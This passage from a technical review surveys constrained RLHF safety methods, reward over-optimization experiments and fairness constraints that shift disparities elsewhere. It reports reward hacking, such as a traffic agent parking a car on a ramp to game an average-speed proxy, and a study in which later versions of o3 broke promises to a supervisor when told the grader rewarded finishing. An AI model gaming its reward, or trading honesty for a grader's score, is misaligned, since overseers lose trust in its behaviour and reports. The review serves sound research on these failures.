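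RePO improved safety without the loss of reward seen in Safe RLHF, as one would expect if making safe answers more cautious had been wasted effort. But RePO also had the lowest average costs in the table, although its objective gives no credit for lowering an answer's cost below zero. Perhaps turning a harmful answer into a refusal takes its cost far below zero in one step.

Peng and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of the rectified penalty alone. For Alpaca-7B, they compared their model with one that Dai and colleagues had trained and released. For Llama, they trained both models but used a learning rate 2.5 times as high for RePO. The three-set experiment is better evidence of offsetting than the table, which better supports the claim that RePO works as a complete recipe.

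### Confidence bounds

A finite sample of prompts can make an average look safer than it is. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF. They set some prompts aside before training. During training they limit the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation, which makes the constraint deliberately strict. Afterwards they run the model on the reserved prompts and calculate an upper confidence bound,

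mean cost + t × s/√m,

where s is the standard deviation of the costs, m the number of prompts, and t a value from Student's t-distribution that depends on the chosen confidence level. If the bound exceeds the limit, the algorithm returns no model at all.

The algorithm has a probability of at most δ, say 10%, of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit. This guarantee holds if the sample mean is normally distributed and users send the same mix of prompts as in training. Chittepu and colleagues note that the second condition can fail, for example when users reword harmful requests to avoid detection.

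In 30 trials with a small model and δ = 10%, no returned model broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, the probability of seeing no failures in 30 trials would be about 4%, so the result is reasonable support for the guarantee. In a separate comparison at five limits from 0 down to −12, with one run for each, HC-RLHF met every limit and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

None of this rules out safety compensation. A model with as many answers at −10 as at +5 has a mean of −2.5 and a standard deviation of 7.5. With 4,000 test prompts and 90% confidence, the upper bound on the mean is about −2.35, so the model easily passes a limit of zero even though half its answers are unsafe. The strict training constraint discourages such a wide spread, but the spread has little effect on the final test result.

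Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model for HC-RLHF on comparisons alone, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues used. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding 3 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well. The zero point of the cost scale is therefore arbitrary. A limit of zero no longer marks the boundary between safe and unsafe answers, and the statistical guarantee applies only to this arbitrary scale.

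### Fixed penalties

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, dispense with the adaptive multiplier. Their objective is

average reward − λ × max(0, average cost − d),

with λ fixed in advance and d as the limit. In the two-action example, where a share p of risky actions gives a reward of 1 + 2p and a cost of 10p, any λ above 0.2 makes p = 0.2 the unique best choice. Below that share there is no penalty and reward rises with p, while above it the penalty outweighs the reward. With the ordinary penalty, by contrast, λ = 0.2 leaves every mixture tied.

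The formula resembles RePO's, but RePO sets negative costs to zero before taking the average, so the costs of −10 and +5 give a violation of 2.5. Pandit and colleagues take the average first, get −2.5, and apply no penalty. They say their method enforces safety in expectation and not for each answer, because they think a limit on the worst answer would make training brittle.

Their cost model makes offsetting harder because it scores answers from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe), which limits how much a refusal can lower the average. With a limit of 0.2, it would take five answers at 0.05 to offset one at 0.9. On the older scale, a single answer at −10 can offset two at +5.

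The certificate is a theorem about the best solution to the penalized problem. That solution must score at least as well as the best compliant model, so λ times its violation can't exceed the reward it gains by violating the limit. If rewards lie between 0 and R, setting λ to R/ε keeps the violation of the average limit below ε. (The theorem allows rewards from −R to R, which requires doubling λ in this argument.) In their experiments, Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate λ by trial without calculating R, and a training run may not find the best solution, so the certificate doesn't cover the trained models.

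### Limits on the whole distribution of costs

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the group behind HC-RLHF, compares the new model's full distribution of costs with the starting model's. The aim is first-order stochastic dominance, which means that the new model exceeds any given cost level no more often than the starting model does. Equivalently, when each model's costs are sorted from lowest to highest, the new model's cost is no higher at any position. A model that meets this condition can't have a worse tail of high costs than the starting model.

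The constraint they train with is weaker. It adds up the gaps at the positions where the new model has the lower cost, counts the other positions as zero, and requires the total to reach a minimum. Suppose half of the old model's answers cost 0 and half cost 5, and the new model's cost −10 and 8. The gaps count as 10 and 0, for an average of 5, although the worse half of the answers has become more harmful. An ordinary average would at least have counted that increase in harm. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that a positive total does not prove dominance, and they offer a version that limits this kind of offsetting by giving more weight to the highest costs. They report that their models were more harmless than Safe RLHF's and about as helpful, including on harmful requests from a test set unrelated to the training data.

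Even full dominance would not show whether the model became safer on any particular prompt, because the comparison pools the answers to all prompts before sorting them. A model could become safer on questions about weapons and more dangerous on questions about medicine.

LARA, which keeps the model's weights frozen and selects among drafts, makes this trade between prompts explicit. Chittepu and colleagues show that, for a given λ, the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^((r − λc)/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Here r is the reward, c the cost and β the strength of the KL penalty. Average cost falls smoothly as λ rises, so a binary search can find the value that meets the average limit. All prompts share this λ, and none has its own limit.

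The guarantees concern different quantities and different prompts. In all of them, cost means the cost model's score.

| Method | What the theory guarantees | Prompts covered |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | The exact solution meets the average limit | Same distribution as in training |
| RePO | With no cap on λ, the exact solution gives no answer a cost above zero | Training prompts |
| HC-RLHF | The returned model meets the average limit with a chosen probability | Same distribution as in the final test |
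| Certifiable Safe RLHF | The exact solution exceeds the average limit by at most ε | Same distribution as in training |
| Stochastic dominance, as trained | The exact solution achieves a minimum total of improvements over the starting model | Same distribution as in training |
| LARA | The exact solution meets the average limit | Same distribution as in the calibration sample |

Only RePO sets a limit for each prompt, and only HC-RLHF tests the finished model before making its promise.

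### The closest model with the right mix

A target mix, such as half of all biographies being about women, needs a different kind of training signal because it can't be measured on a single text. If a model received a fixed reward for every biography of a woman and there were no KL penalty, it would write only about women. Khalifa and colleagues avoid this by looking for a distribution of texts that meets the target and is otherwise as close as possible to the original model.

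Let a(x) be the probability that the original model produces text x, and let φ(x) be 1 if the text is about a woman and 0 otherwise. Among all distributions c whose average φ is 0.5, they choose the one that minimizes the KL divergence, Σ c(x) log(c(x)/a(x)). Introducing a multiplier λ for the target and another, ν, for the requirement that probabilities add up to one, and setting the derivative with respect to each c(x) to zero, gives

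log(c(x)/a(x)) + 1 − λφ(x) − ν = 0.

The solution is p(x) = a(x)e^(λφ(x))/Z, where the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The solution is unique because any other distribution that meets the target diverges from the original by more than p does, and the difference is exactly that distribution's divergence from p. LARA's formula has the same form, with reward and cost in place of φ.

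Khalifa and colleagues started with a version of GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia biographies, of which only 7.4% were about women. To reach 50%, e^λ has to be about 12.5, so the solution makes each biography of a woman 12.5 times as likely as before, relative to any biography of a man. Relative probabilities within each group stay the same. If the original model mostly describes women as somebody's wife, the ideal solution does so in the same proportion of women's biographies while meeting the 50% target exactly.

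The mix of professions can change as a side effect. Suppose 30% of the original model's biographies of women and 8% of its biographies of men were about artists. The overall share of artists would rise from just under 10% to 19%.

### Reaching the target in practice

The formula gives the relative probability of any two texts, but a language model writes one word at a time and can't sample from p directly. Khalifa and colleagues first find λ by taking a large sample from the original model, weighting each text by e^(λφ(x)), and adjusting λ until the weighted average of φ(x) meets the target. They then train a new model to imitate p. A proposal model, at first the original one, writes texts, and training raises the probability of each text in proportion to its probability under p divided by its probability under the proposal. When the new model is closer to p than the proposal is, it replaces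 the proposal.

The share of biographies about women rose from 7.4% to about 36%, well short of the 50% target. Another test had four targets at once. Science rose from 1.5% to about 20% and art from about 10% to 31.6%, both against targets of 40%. Sports fell from 19.5% to 11.9%, close to its target of 10%, and business was near 10% from the start. When the targets were 100% scientists and 50% women, 74.7% of the biographies were about scientists and 28.8% were about women.

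The shortfall comes from the imitation step, since p meets the targets almost exactly. Khalifa and colleagues calculate λ once, from the original model's texts, and do not raise it if the trained model falls short. An adaptive multiplier would keep rising while the model fell short, but might also move the model further from the original.

"A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation" examined the effects on the rest of the text mainly in 17 tests where every text had to satisfy a requirement, such as containing a certain word or sounding very positive. Ordinary reinforcement learning met the requirements quickly but lost variety. One model trained this way to sound very positive produced the sentence "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" in all 10,000 samples. Adding a KL penalty, which discourages drift from the original model, reduced that sentence's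 share to 44%. The paper's own method kept a richer vocabulary and had the best overall diversity, but it met the requirement less often.

That trade-off may be hard to avoid. Khalifa and colleagues also trained GPT-2 directly on about 4,100 of its own texts that contained the word "amazing". When the model best predicted unseen texts of the same kind, only 56% of its output contained the word. At higher rates, the model was also memorizing the training texts.

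The main results for the biographies are the shares of women and of professions. These shares don't measure whether the biographies of women became fuller or less stereotyped, and the derivation gives no reason to expect that they did. *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (2021) keeps the same formula, with scientists' biographies as its example, and focuses on drawing texts from p more faithfully. Better sampling would close the gap to 50%, but it would also reproduce more closely how the original model writes about women.

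### When another model keeps the score

All of these methods depend on a learned score. Dai and colleagues' first cost model correctly classified 95.6% of test answers as safe or unsafe. Accuracy fell to about 85% in the later rounds, after the harder prompts were added to the data. Peng and colleagues used the first cost model for both training and scoring. Its 4.4% error rate is higher than the share of their best model's answers that it classified as unsafe, which was 3.9%.

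RePO's models were also the safest in the second evaluation, which used GPT-4, but the other methods compared differently. For Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF's safety rate was ten percentage points higher than SACPO's when judged by the cost model, but eight points lower when judged by GPT-4. Safety rates were also much lower throughout the GPT-4 evaluation. Most of its prompts were different, so the gap may reflect harder questions as well as errors in the cost model.

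Pandit and colleagues argue that the cost model in Safe RLHF responds more to alarming words than to meaning. It rated one reply as unsafe even though the reply said that you can't realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and should call a locksmith. They attribute this to the training data, in which five answers to a prompt yield ten comparisons but only five safety labels. The comparisons can therefore push a safe answer's cost above zero, the threshold for unsafe, just because the other answers were safer.

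In their test on 1,000 prompts, this cost model accepted only 94 of the Safe RLHF model's answers, while human experts confirmed at least 714 as safe. That result is hard to reconcile with the 90.6% that Peng and colleagues obtained with a cost model of the same kind. The prompts differed, but the gap is large enough that the two teams may also have converted the scores differently. Safe RLHF's cost model also did badly on XSTest, an outside set of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. It scored 0.07 out of 1, compared with 0.91 for the new cost model and 0.89 for human judges.

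Even a better cost model can overrate the safety of the system trained on it. On 120 prompts designed to get around safety training, Pandit and colleagues' own cost model rated 106 of their model's answers safe and only 22 of Safe RLHF's. When people compared the two models on 1,172 prompts, they also judged the new one more harmless overall, but by a much smaller margin (677 times to 455).

A target mix inherits errors in a similar way. Suppose a classifier marks 7.4% of biographies as being about women, but biographies of men make up 2 of those 7.4 percentage points, and the classifier misses no biographies of women. The formula raises the probability of every marked text by the same factor, so the errors keep their proportion among the marked texts. When the measured share reaches 50%, the true share is about 36%. That figure assumes the model closest to the original. A system that optimizes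 harder for the classifier's label may produce more of the texts that the classifier gets wrong, a problem known as over-optimization.

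## Experiments that vary the strength of the optimizer

The most direct way to test whether stronger optimizers route around constraints more would be to fix a cost model and a limit, train models of several sizes under them, and have people judge the answers for harm. If they found more harm in the larger models' answers at the same measured cost, strength would be making the problem worse. Researchers have mostly run a simpler experiment, holding a flawed reward fixed and varying the optimizer. This is still informative because, at any fixed multiplier λ, a constrained system maximizes reward minus λ times measured cost, and that score inherits every flaw in the cost measure. The simpler experiment does leave out the adjustment of λ.

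### Larger networks and flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four simulated settings: road traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They defined a true reward for each setting, then trained the agents on proxies that differed from it, nine in all. They varied the strength of the optimizer mainly by changing the size of the agents' neural networks. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the setting.

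With five of the nine proxies, the agents' true reward fell to a low level as they got better at the proxy. In four of those five cases, the fall was abrupt because the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour beyond a certain network size.

The clearest case is a car joining a highway. The true reward depended on average commute time, but the proxy used average speed instead. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars a little. Agents with larger networks kept the car parked on the ramp. Suppose 19 cars travel at 20 metres per second when the last car stays on the ramp, and all 20 travel at 17 when it merges. Parking that car raises the average speed from 17 to 19, although its passengers never arrive. A constraint that set a minimum average speed would reward the same offsetting, in which the other cars' higher speed makes up for the parked car.

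Another traffic proxy, which measured speed only near the merge, also produced an abrupt fall in true reward. This fits the pattern of displacement. Pan and colleagues compare the situation to a city that monitors only its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

Factors other than network size also mattered. When Pan and colleagues let traffic agents control their acceleration more finely, true reward fell while the proxy stayed roughly constant. More testing in the simulated epidemic, which gave the agent better information, had a similar but weaker effect. In both cases, an operator who monitored only the proxy would have had no warning.

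Some of these results depend on a debatable choice of true reward. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, which the proxy rewarded, but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they define the true reward as the patient's expected bill, at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit. Many patients would pay for the lower risk. The traffic result is stronger evidence, because hardly anyone would think it acceptable for a car never to leave the ramp.

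A proxy can also look good before anyone optimizes it. In most of the settings where true reward fell, proxy and true reward were still positively correlated from run to run, even in fully trained agents. The correlation was negative only for the proxy that replaced commute time with speed. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a small, trusted network, but every detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

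### How far a learned score can be pushed

Language models allow a more exact test, because researchers can increase the optimization pressure in small steps. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimized a language model against one of the smaller reward models and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

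They measured the amount of optimization by how far the model had drifted from its starting point, in KL divergence. Suppose a model's answers originally fell in some set one time in 400. If the model came to give only answers from that set, in the same relative proportions as before, the divergence would be the natural log of 400, or about 6.

One way to optimize is best-of-n sampling, in which the model drafts n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The divergence is then log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 drafts and 10 for 60,000. The other way is reinforcement learning. With d for the square root of the divergence, the gold score, relative to the starting model, followed

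- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the early gains, and β reflects how fast they turn into losses. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000 drafts.

For best-of-n, setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β), and all the gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. The smaller reward model's score keeps rising throughout the decline.

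Random errors can't explain a decline. If the proxy is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold score on average, so the expected gold score still rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

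*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same shape in methods that train on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper also tested a training objective that corrected for answer length, a known symptom of over-optimization. The correction did not reduce over-optimization and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues also tested a penalty on the divergence. Divergence is an average over outputs, so a limit on it is an aggregate constraint. At any given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so it widened the gap between them. Its only benefit was to make the model settle earlier, as stopping training early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

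Improving the reward model helped more. Larger reward models had a lower β, so the gold score peaked later, and more comparisons generally gave higher gold scores. However, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out, Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data, so an engineer can't use their formulas to calculate how many more comparisons stronger optimization would require.

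They also calculated, but did not test experimentally, the effect of replacing the reward model during training. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, training in k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, adds βd log k to the final gold score. The calculation supports Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's advice to revise a proxy regularly.

### Constraints that stop at the peak

If a score is useful up to a known point, a constraint can hold it there. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) built a training method on this idea in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. Their results are the strongest evidence that constraints can remedy over-optimization.

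"Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF" reports experiments on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, trained to continue everyday conversations. Training used two rewards. METEOR measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and an intent score measured whether the reply had the same purpose, such as asking a question. The true score was an average of other automatic measures of text quality and variety. When the model was trained on either reward alone, the true score rose and then fell. The value of a reward at the turning point is called its proxy point.

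The two rewards interact, so Moskovitz and colleagues plotted the true score against both, fitted a smooth surface to the data from several runs, and used its highest point to set the two thresholds jointly. These thresholds worked better than ones found for each reward separately.

Their most successful method then solves

minimize KL(π, π₀) subject to J₁(π) = θ₁ and J₂(π) = θ₂,

where π₀ is the starting model, J₁ and J₂ are the average rewards, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the thresholds. Each reward has a learned multiplier. It can become negative, so training can push a reward back down after it overshoots. Khalifa and colleagues' method for target mixes solves a problem of the same form, with the share of biographies about women in place of the reward.

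This method had the highest true score at the end of training. A version that required each reward only to reach its threshold came a close second, perhaps because its intent score kept rising past the useful point. Moskovitz and colleagues made the comparison fairer by allowing ordinary training the same number of preliminary runs to find good fixed weights. They then increased the optimization by training for three times as long as planned, and the constrained model's true score held up better than the fixed-weight model's.

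The choice of objective probably explains much of this success. Once the model reaches its reward thresholds, training optimizes only for closeness to the starting model, so exploiting errors in the rewards brings little benefit. Safe RLHF, by contrast, keeps pushing a chatbot's helpfulness score higher while the limit holds. Moskovitz and colleagues also tested a version that maximized both rewards subject to an upper limit on each. It stayed under the limits but had a lower true score than the other constrained methods, which they attribute to unstable training.

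The thresholds also had to be accurate, since moving them 10% up or down reduced the final true score. When the thresholds were too high, training pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful, and the constraint worsened this by requiring rewards that high.

Finding the thresholds requires measuring the true score, at least occasionally. The surface method also requires training models past the point where quality starts to fall, in order to locate it. This is acceptable when the result is dull conversation, but much less so when it is a harm that appears only after release. Another procedure needs less training because it adjusts the thresholds during a single run. It starts with a few candidate pairs, trains the model to meet each one, measures the true score, and uses a standard search algorithm (Nelder–Mead) to propose better pairs. This took 256,000 training steps, compared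 with about 1.3 million for ten runs of the usual length. In one run it settled on a local peak instead of the best one, and Moskovitz and colleagues note that the range of achievable thresholds was small, which made the search easier.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) repeated the approach with a language model as the reward model. It found the threshold in the same way, by training without a divergence penalty and plotting the result against a gold model.

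A threshold found with one optimizer may be wrong for another. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning needed a higher proxy score than best-of-n to achieve the same early gain in gold score, but its gold score later peaked higher. The same proxy score therefore corresponded to different true quality depending on the optimizer. A company that switched to a stronger training method would have to remeasure its thresholds.

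### Reward-seeking during reinforcement learning

A model can do well on a measured signal because it does what its developers intended, or because it has learned to track the signal. These two causes are hard to tell apart when they lead to the same answers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them by changing what a model had learned about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs.

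Researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy learned, for example, that the grader rewards double quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership favours single ones. The other learned the reverse. If the first copy then uses double quotation marks more often than the second, the model is following the grader over the leadership. The opposing authority is needed because, in earlier trials without one, models inferred that everyone shared whatever preference the documents described.

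The method correctly identified the authority that each of three specially trained test models followed. Højmark and colleagues then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Over the run, the models' coding style increasingly followed the grader. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and leadership, the results changed comparatively little.

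A test of honesty made the model choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late model already broke its promise in most cases before it saw any of these documents, so the documents about rewarding task completion barely changed its behaviour. The documents about rewarding honesty had the large effect. More training had made the model's honesty depend more on whether the grader rewarded it.

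The experiment by Højmark and colleagues is good evidence that more optimization can tie a model's behaviour more closely to the measured signal. For a constrained model, that signal includes the cost score, so a reward-seeking model would probably comply where the score is right and exploit it where it is wrong. Training against a monitor's verdict can also reduce what the monitor flags more than it reduces the conduct itself. But Højmark and colleagues didn't impose a cost limit or adjust a multiplier. They also created the conflict between grader and developer themselves, so their experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary constraint would produce one.

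*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the test to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One individual's replication on a different model can't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that the amount or type of training matters.

### Why some behaviours spread

Recent work tries to explain which behaviours become more common during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures behind these changes. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation from evolutionary biology to the same problem.

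In its simplest form, the equation says that a trait spreads in proportion to its covariance with success. Let s be 1 if an answer has some trait and 0 otherwise. If a small training step raises each answer's probability in proportion to its reward r relative to the average, the share of answers with the trait changes by

η Cov(r, s),

where η is the size of the step. The trait need not cause the reward. In a constructed test, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* assigned reward by a hidden quality and made the trait merely correlated with it. Positively correlated traits became more common and negatively correlated ones rarer, as the equation predicts. A trait that no answer displayed at the start could not spread at all.

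Neither work is about aggregate constraints, but the equation extends to them easily. With reward minus λ times measured cost c in place of r, the change becomes

η[Cov(r, s) − λ Cov(c, s)].

This formula does not include true cost. Suppose answers with a certain disclaimer are slightly less helpful (a covariance of −0.01 with reward) but have a lower measured cost (a covariance of −0.05). The disclaimer becomes rarer when λ is below 0.2 and more common when λ is above 0.2, whether or not it makes anyone safer.

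The formula also suggests that greater capability gives training more traits to amplify, both good and bad, because a wider search produces more kinds of answers. For example, if a small network never parks the car on the ramp, training can't make it do so more often.

The diversity of training may also matter. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, the rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more diverse training must be for it to dominate. This is still a hypothesis, and the model doesn't include a constraint.

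### When stronger models comply at less cost

A more capable system can also find better ways to comply. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score, which normally comes from destroying enemies. Larger networks typically steered better, shot less, survived much longer and earned more points by passing checkpoints. This is close to what a designer of constraints hopes for, since the restriction on shooting hindered the stronger agents less. However, some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it was safe and had no need to shoot.

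Four of the nine proxies in the study by Pan and colleagues did no harm as networks grew. One of the four, another Riverraid proxy, put too little weight on smooth movement. But when they trained an agent on a proxy of that kind for longer, the agent's true reward rose and then fell. So a proxy that is safe for larger networks may still fail under longer training.

Gao and colleagues found no sign that larger language models over-optimize more. They compared models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger model started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. They repeated the test with a much larger reward model and got similar results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* even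 found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

These results and the traffic experiment compare models in different ways, which may explain why they seem to contradict each other. Pan and colleagues compared networks after training, so a larger network could optimize the proxy further. Gao and colleagues compared their two models at equal divergence, which holds the amount of optimization roughly fixed. The larger model also had a lower divergence after the same number of training steps. Size may therefore do little harm by itself and matter mainly when it lets training optimize the proxy further or find a strategy that a smaller model can't carry out.

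Gao and colleagues acknowledge that two model sizes are limited evidence for a general rule. They also say that their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that their formulas may fail for models that can. The late version of o3 is a reason to take that warning seriously, because its honesty depended heavily on what the grader rewarded.

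## Tests outside the constrained metric

An off-metric test checks a constrained model on a second measure that serves the same purpose as the constrained one. For example, if a platform controls who receives each ad impression, the second measure could be how many different people see the ad.

Suppose a lender trains its model to approve men and women at equal rates, and the gap in approval rates falls from ten percentage points to zero. The lender then checks a second measure, the gap in average loan size. If that gap grows from $1,000 to $3,000, the constraint has moved the disparity from approvals to loan sizes. If it stays at $1,000, the intervention was narrow and corrected only approvals. If it shrinks, the improvement has carried over to loan sizes.

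An auditor who sees only the finished model and finds a gap of $3,000 can't tell which of these explanations is right without the earlier figure. The second measure also has to be a good one. If the women in the sample asked for smaller loans, a gap in loan size is weak evidence of unfairness.

### Demographic parity and the reductions method

A classifier h gives each person, described by features X, a decision of 0 or 1. It satisfies demographic parity if every group has the same chance of a positive decision:

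P[h(X) = 1 | A = a] = P[h(X) = 1] for every group a,

where A is a protected attribute such as sex or race. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, describe this as a stronger version of the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines, under which no group's selection rate may fall below 80% of the highest group's. They also point out a known flaw. A classifier can comply by judging one group carefully and picking at random from the other, provided the rates match.

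Their method minimizes the error rate subject to limits on these gaps, using the Lagrangian

L(Q, λ) = err(Q) + Σ λ_k(gap_k − c_k).

Q is a probability distribution over classifiers, err(Q) is its error rate, and c_k is the gap the designer allows. For fixed multipliers, finding the best classifier reduces to an ordinary learning problem in which different mistakes carry different penalties. The method is named after this reduction.

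Suppose half of all job applicants are men, the current classifier favours them, and the multipliers are 0.1 for men and −0.1 for women. The method then adds 0.2 to the loss for accepting a man and subtracts 0.2 from the loss for accepting a woman. Before this adjustment, a mistake has a loss of 1 and a correct decision has a loss of 0. If an applicant has a probability p of being a good hire, the expected loss is p for rejection and 1 − p plus the adjustment for acceptance. The rule that minimizes the expected loss accepts men when p is above 0.6 and women when p is above 0.4.

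After each round, the method adds the remaining gaps to a running total and computes new multipliers from it, which makes the method another form of integral control. The final classifier picks at random among the classifiers from all the rounds. A simpler version tries a grid of multipliers and keeps one classifier. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) describes how the open-source toolkit AIF360 implements it. The user sets a bound on each group's difference from the overall average, so two groups can differ from each other by up to twice that bound.

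Agarwal and colleagues tested the main version on data about income, reoffending, bar exams and occupations, holding back a quarter of the records for testing. Almost all the methods they compared reduced or removed the disparity with little loss of accuracy, though the loss was larger on the Dutch occupation data. The constraint therefore still worked reasonably well on new people. But the test measured the same disparity that training had limited, so it could not show how the classifiers chose among people within each group.

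### Hiring by hair length

The rule with thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4 requires each applicant's sex as an input. Without it, the classifier can only estimate sex from the other features. Let q be the probability, given those features, that an applicant is a woman. With the same multipliers, the average adjustment is 0.2(1 − q) − 0.2q, and the threshold becomes 0.6 − 0.2q. A woman with features typical of men, say q = 0.1, must meet a threshold of 0.58, compared with 0.5 without any constraint. A man with q = 0.9 needs only 0.42.

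Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, studied models of this kind, which use the protected attribute in training but not when they make decisions. The motive for this design is legal, because US law forbids employment decisions based on certain protected characteristics. Withholding the attribute from the finished model seems to avoid such decisions while still equalizing outcomes. Agarwal and colleagues list the same feature as an advantage of their method, although they gave every classifier the attribute in their experiments.

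Lipton and colleagues generated 2,000 artificial job candidates. In the data, past hiring depended only on work experience, and a candidate with a little over ten years had an even chance of being hired. Women averaged 5 years of experience and men 11. Women also had longer hair, which had never affected hiring. The researchers then trained a classifier using a method by Zafar and others that constrains the correlation between sex and the decision.

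The classifier nearly equalized the hiring rates by favouring long hair, which brought women's rate to 105% of men's. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience whom employers would have hired before, and it accepted several long-haired men whose experience alone would not have been enough.

Employers are unlikely to knowingly give a hiring model data on hair length, so the researchers repeated the test with about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Admission rates for men and women were almost equal, so they created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features were weak predictors of gender. Given one man and one woman, a model using those features would have correctly identified the woman 59% of the time.

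In the test half of the data, the constraint caused the rejection of 43 applicants whom the unconstrained model would have admitted, including five women. The harm to these five is a case of displacement from a gap between groups to unfairness within them. The scale was small, since the decision stayed the same for about 4,000 other applicants.

*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* compares this with setting a separate threshold for each group. The paper proves that, for any given pair of acceptance rates, no rule is more accurate than accepting the people with the highest estimated probability in each group. Separate thresholds also preserve the order within each group. In the admissions data, women's acceptance rate was 71.4% of men's without a constraint. The constraint method could raise it to at most 77.6%. Separate thresholds raised it to 78.3% with the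 same accuracy, and to about 100% with a further accuracy loss of less than 1%.

In tests on five public data sets, the constraint method sometimes failed to improve even the measure it constrained. For income prediction, the ratio between the groups' rates of positive decisions fell from 31% to 29%, while separate thresholds reached 52.9% at the same accuracy. Lipton and colleagues attribute these failures to approximations in that method, but the theorem about accuracy applies to any classifier that doesn't take the attribute as an input.

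A stronger optimizer has a mixed effect here. If the features reveal sex completely, q is always 0 or 1, and a sufficiently powerful learner reproduces the separate thresholds exactly. Nobody then loses a place for resembling the other group, but the model acts as if it had been given each person's sex. Individuals fare worst when the features reveal sex only in part.

The model equalizes hiring rates but undervalues some qualified women more than before. That satisfies an employer who only wants equal rates, but not one who wants to stop undervaluing qualified women. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes how an admissions model could reach parity by favouring subfields that more women have historically chosen, such as human–computer interaction, over machine learning. The paper warns that once people respond to these incentives, the model could amplify the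 injustice it was meant to correct.

### Fair to each group, unfair to their combinations

Separate thresholds for men and women don't help with a disparity that appears only when sex and race are considered together. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that accepts all black men and all white women, and nobody else. If there are 100 people in each combination of sex and race, it accepts 100 of the 200 people of each sex and 100 of the 200 people of each race.

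| | Men | Women | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Acceptance rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The classifier satisfies demographic parity by sex and by race, yet it rejects every black woman. It offsets these rejections by accepting black men and other women at higher rates, which is similar to safety compensation in language models.

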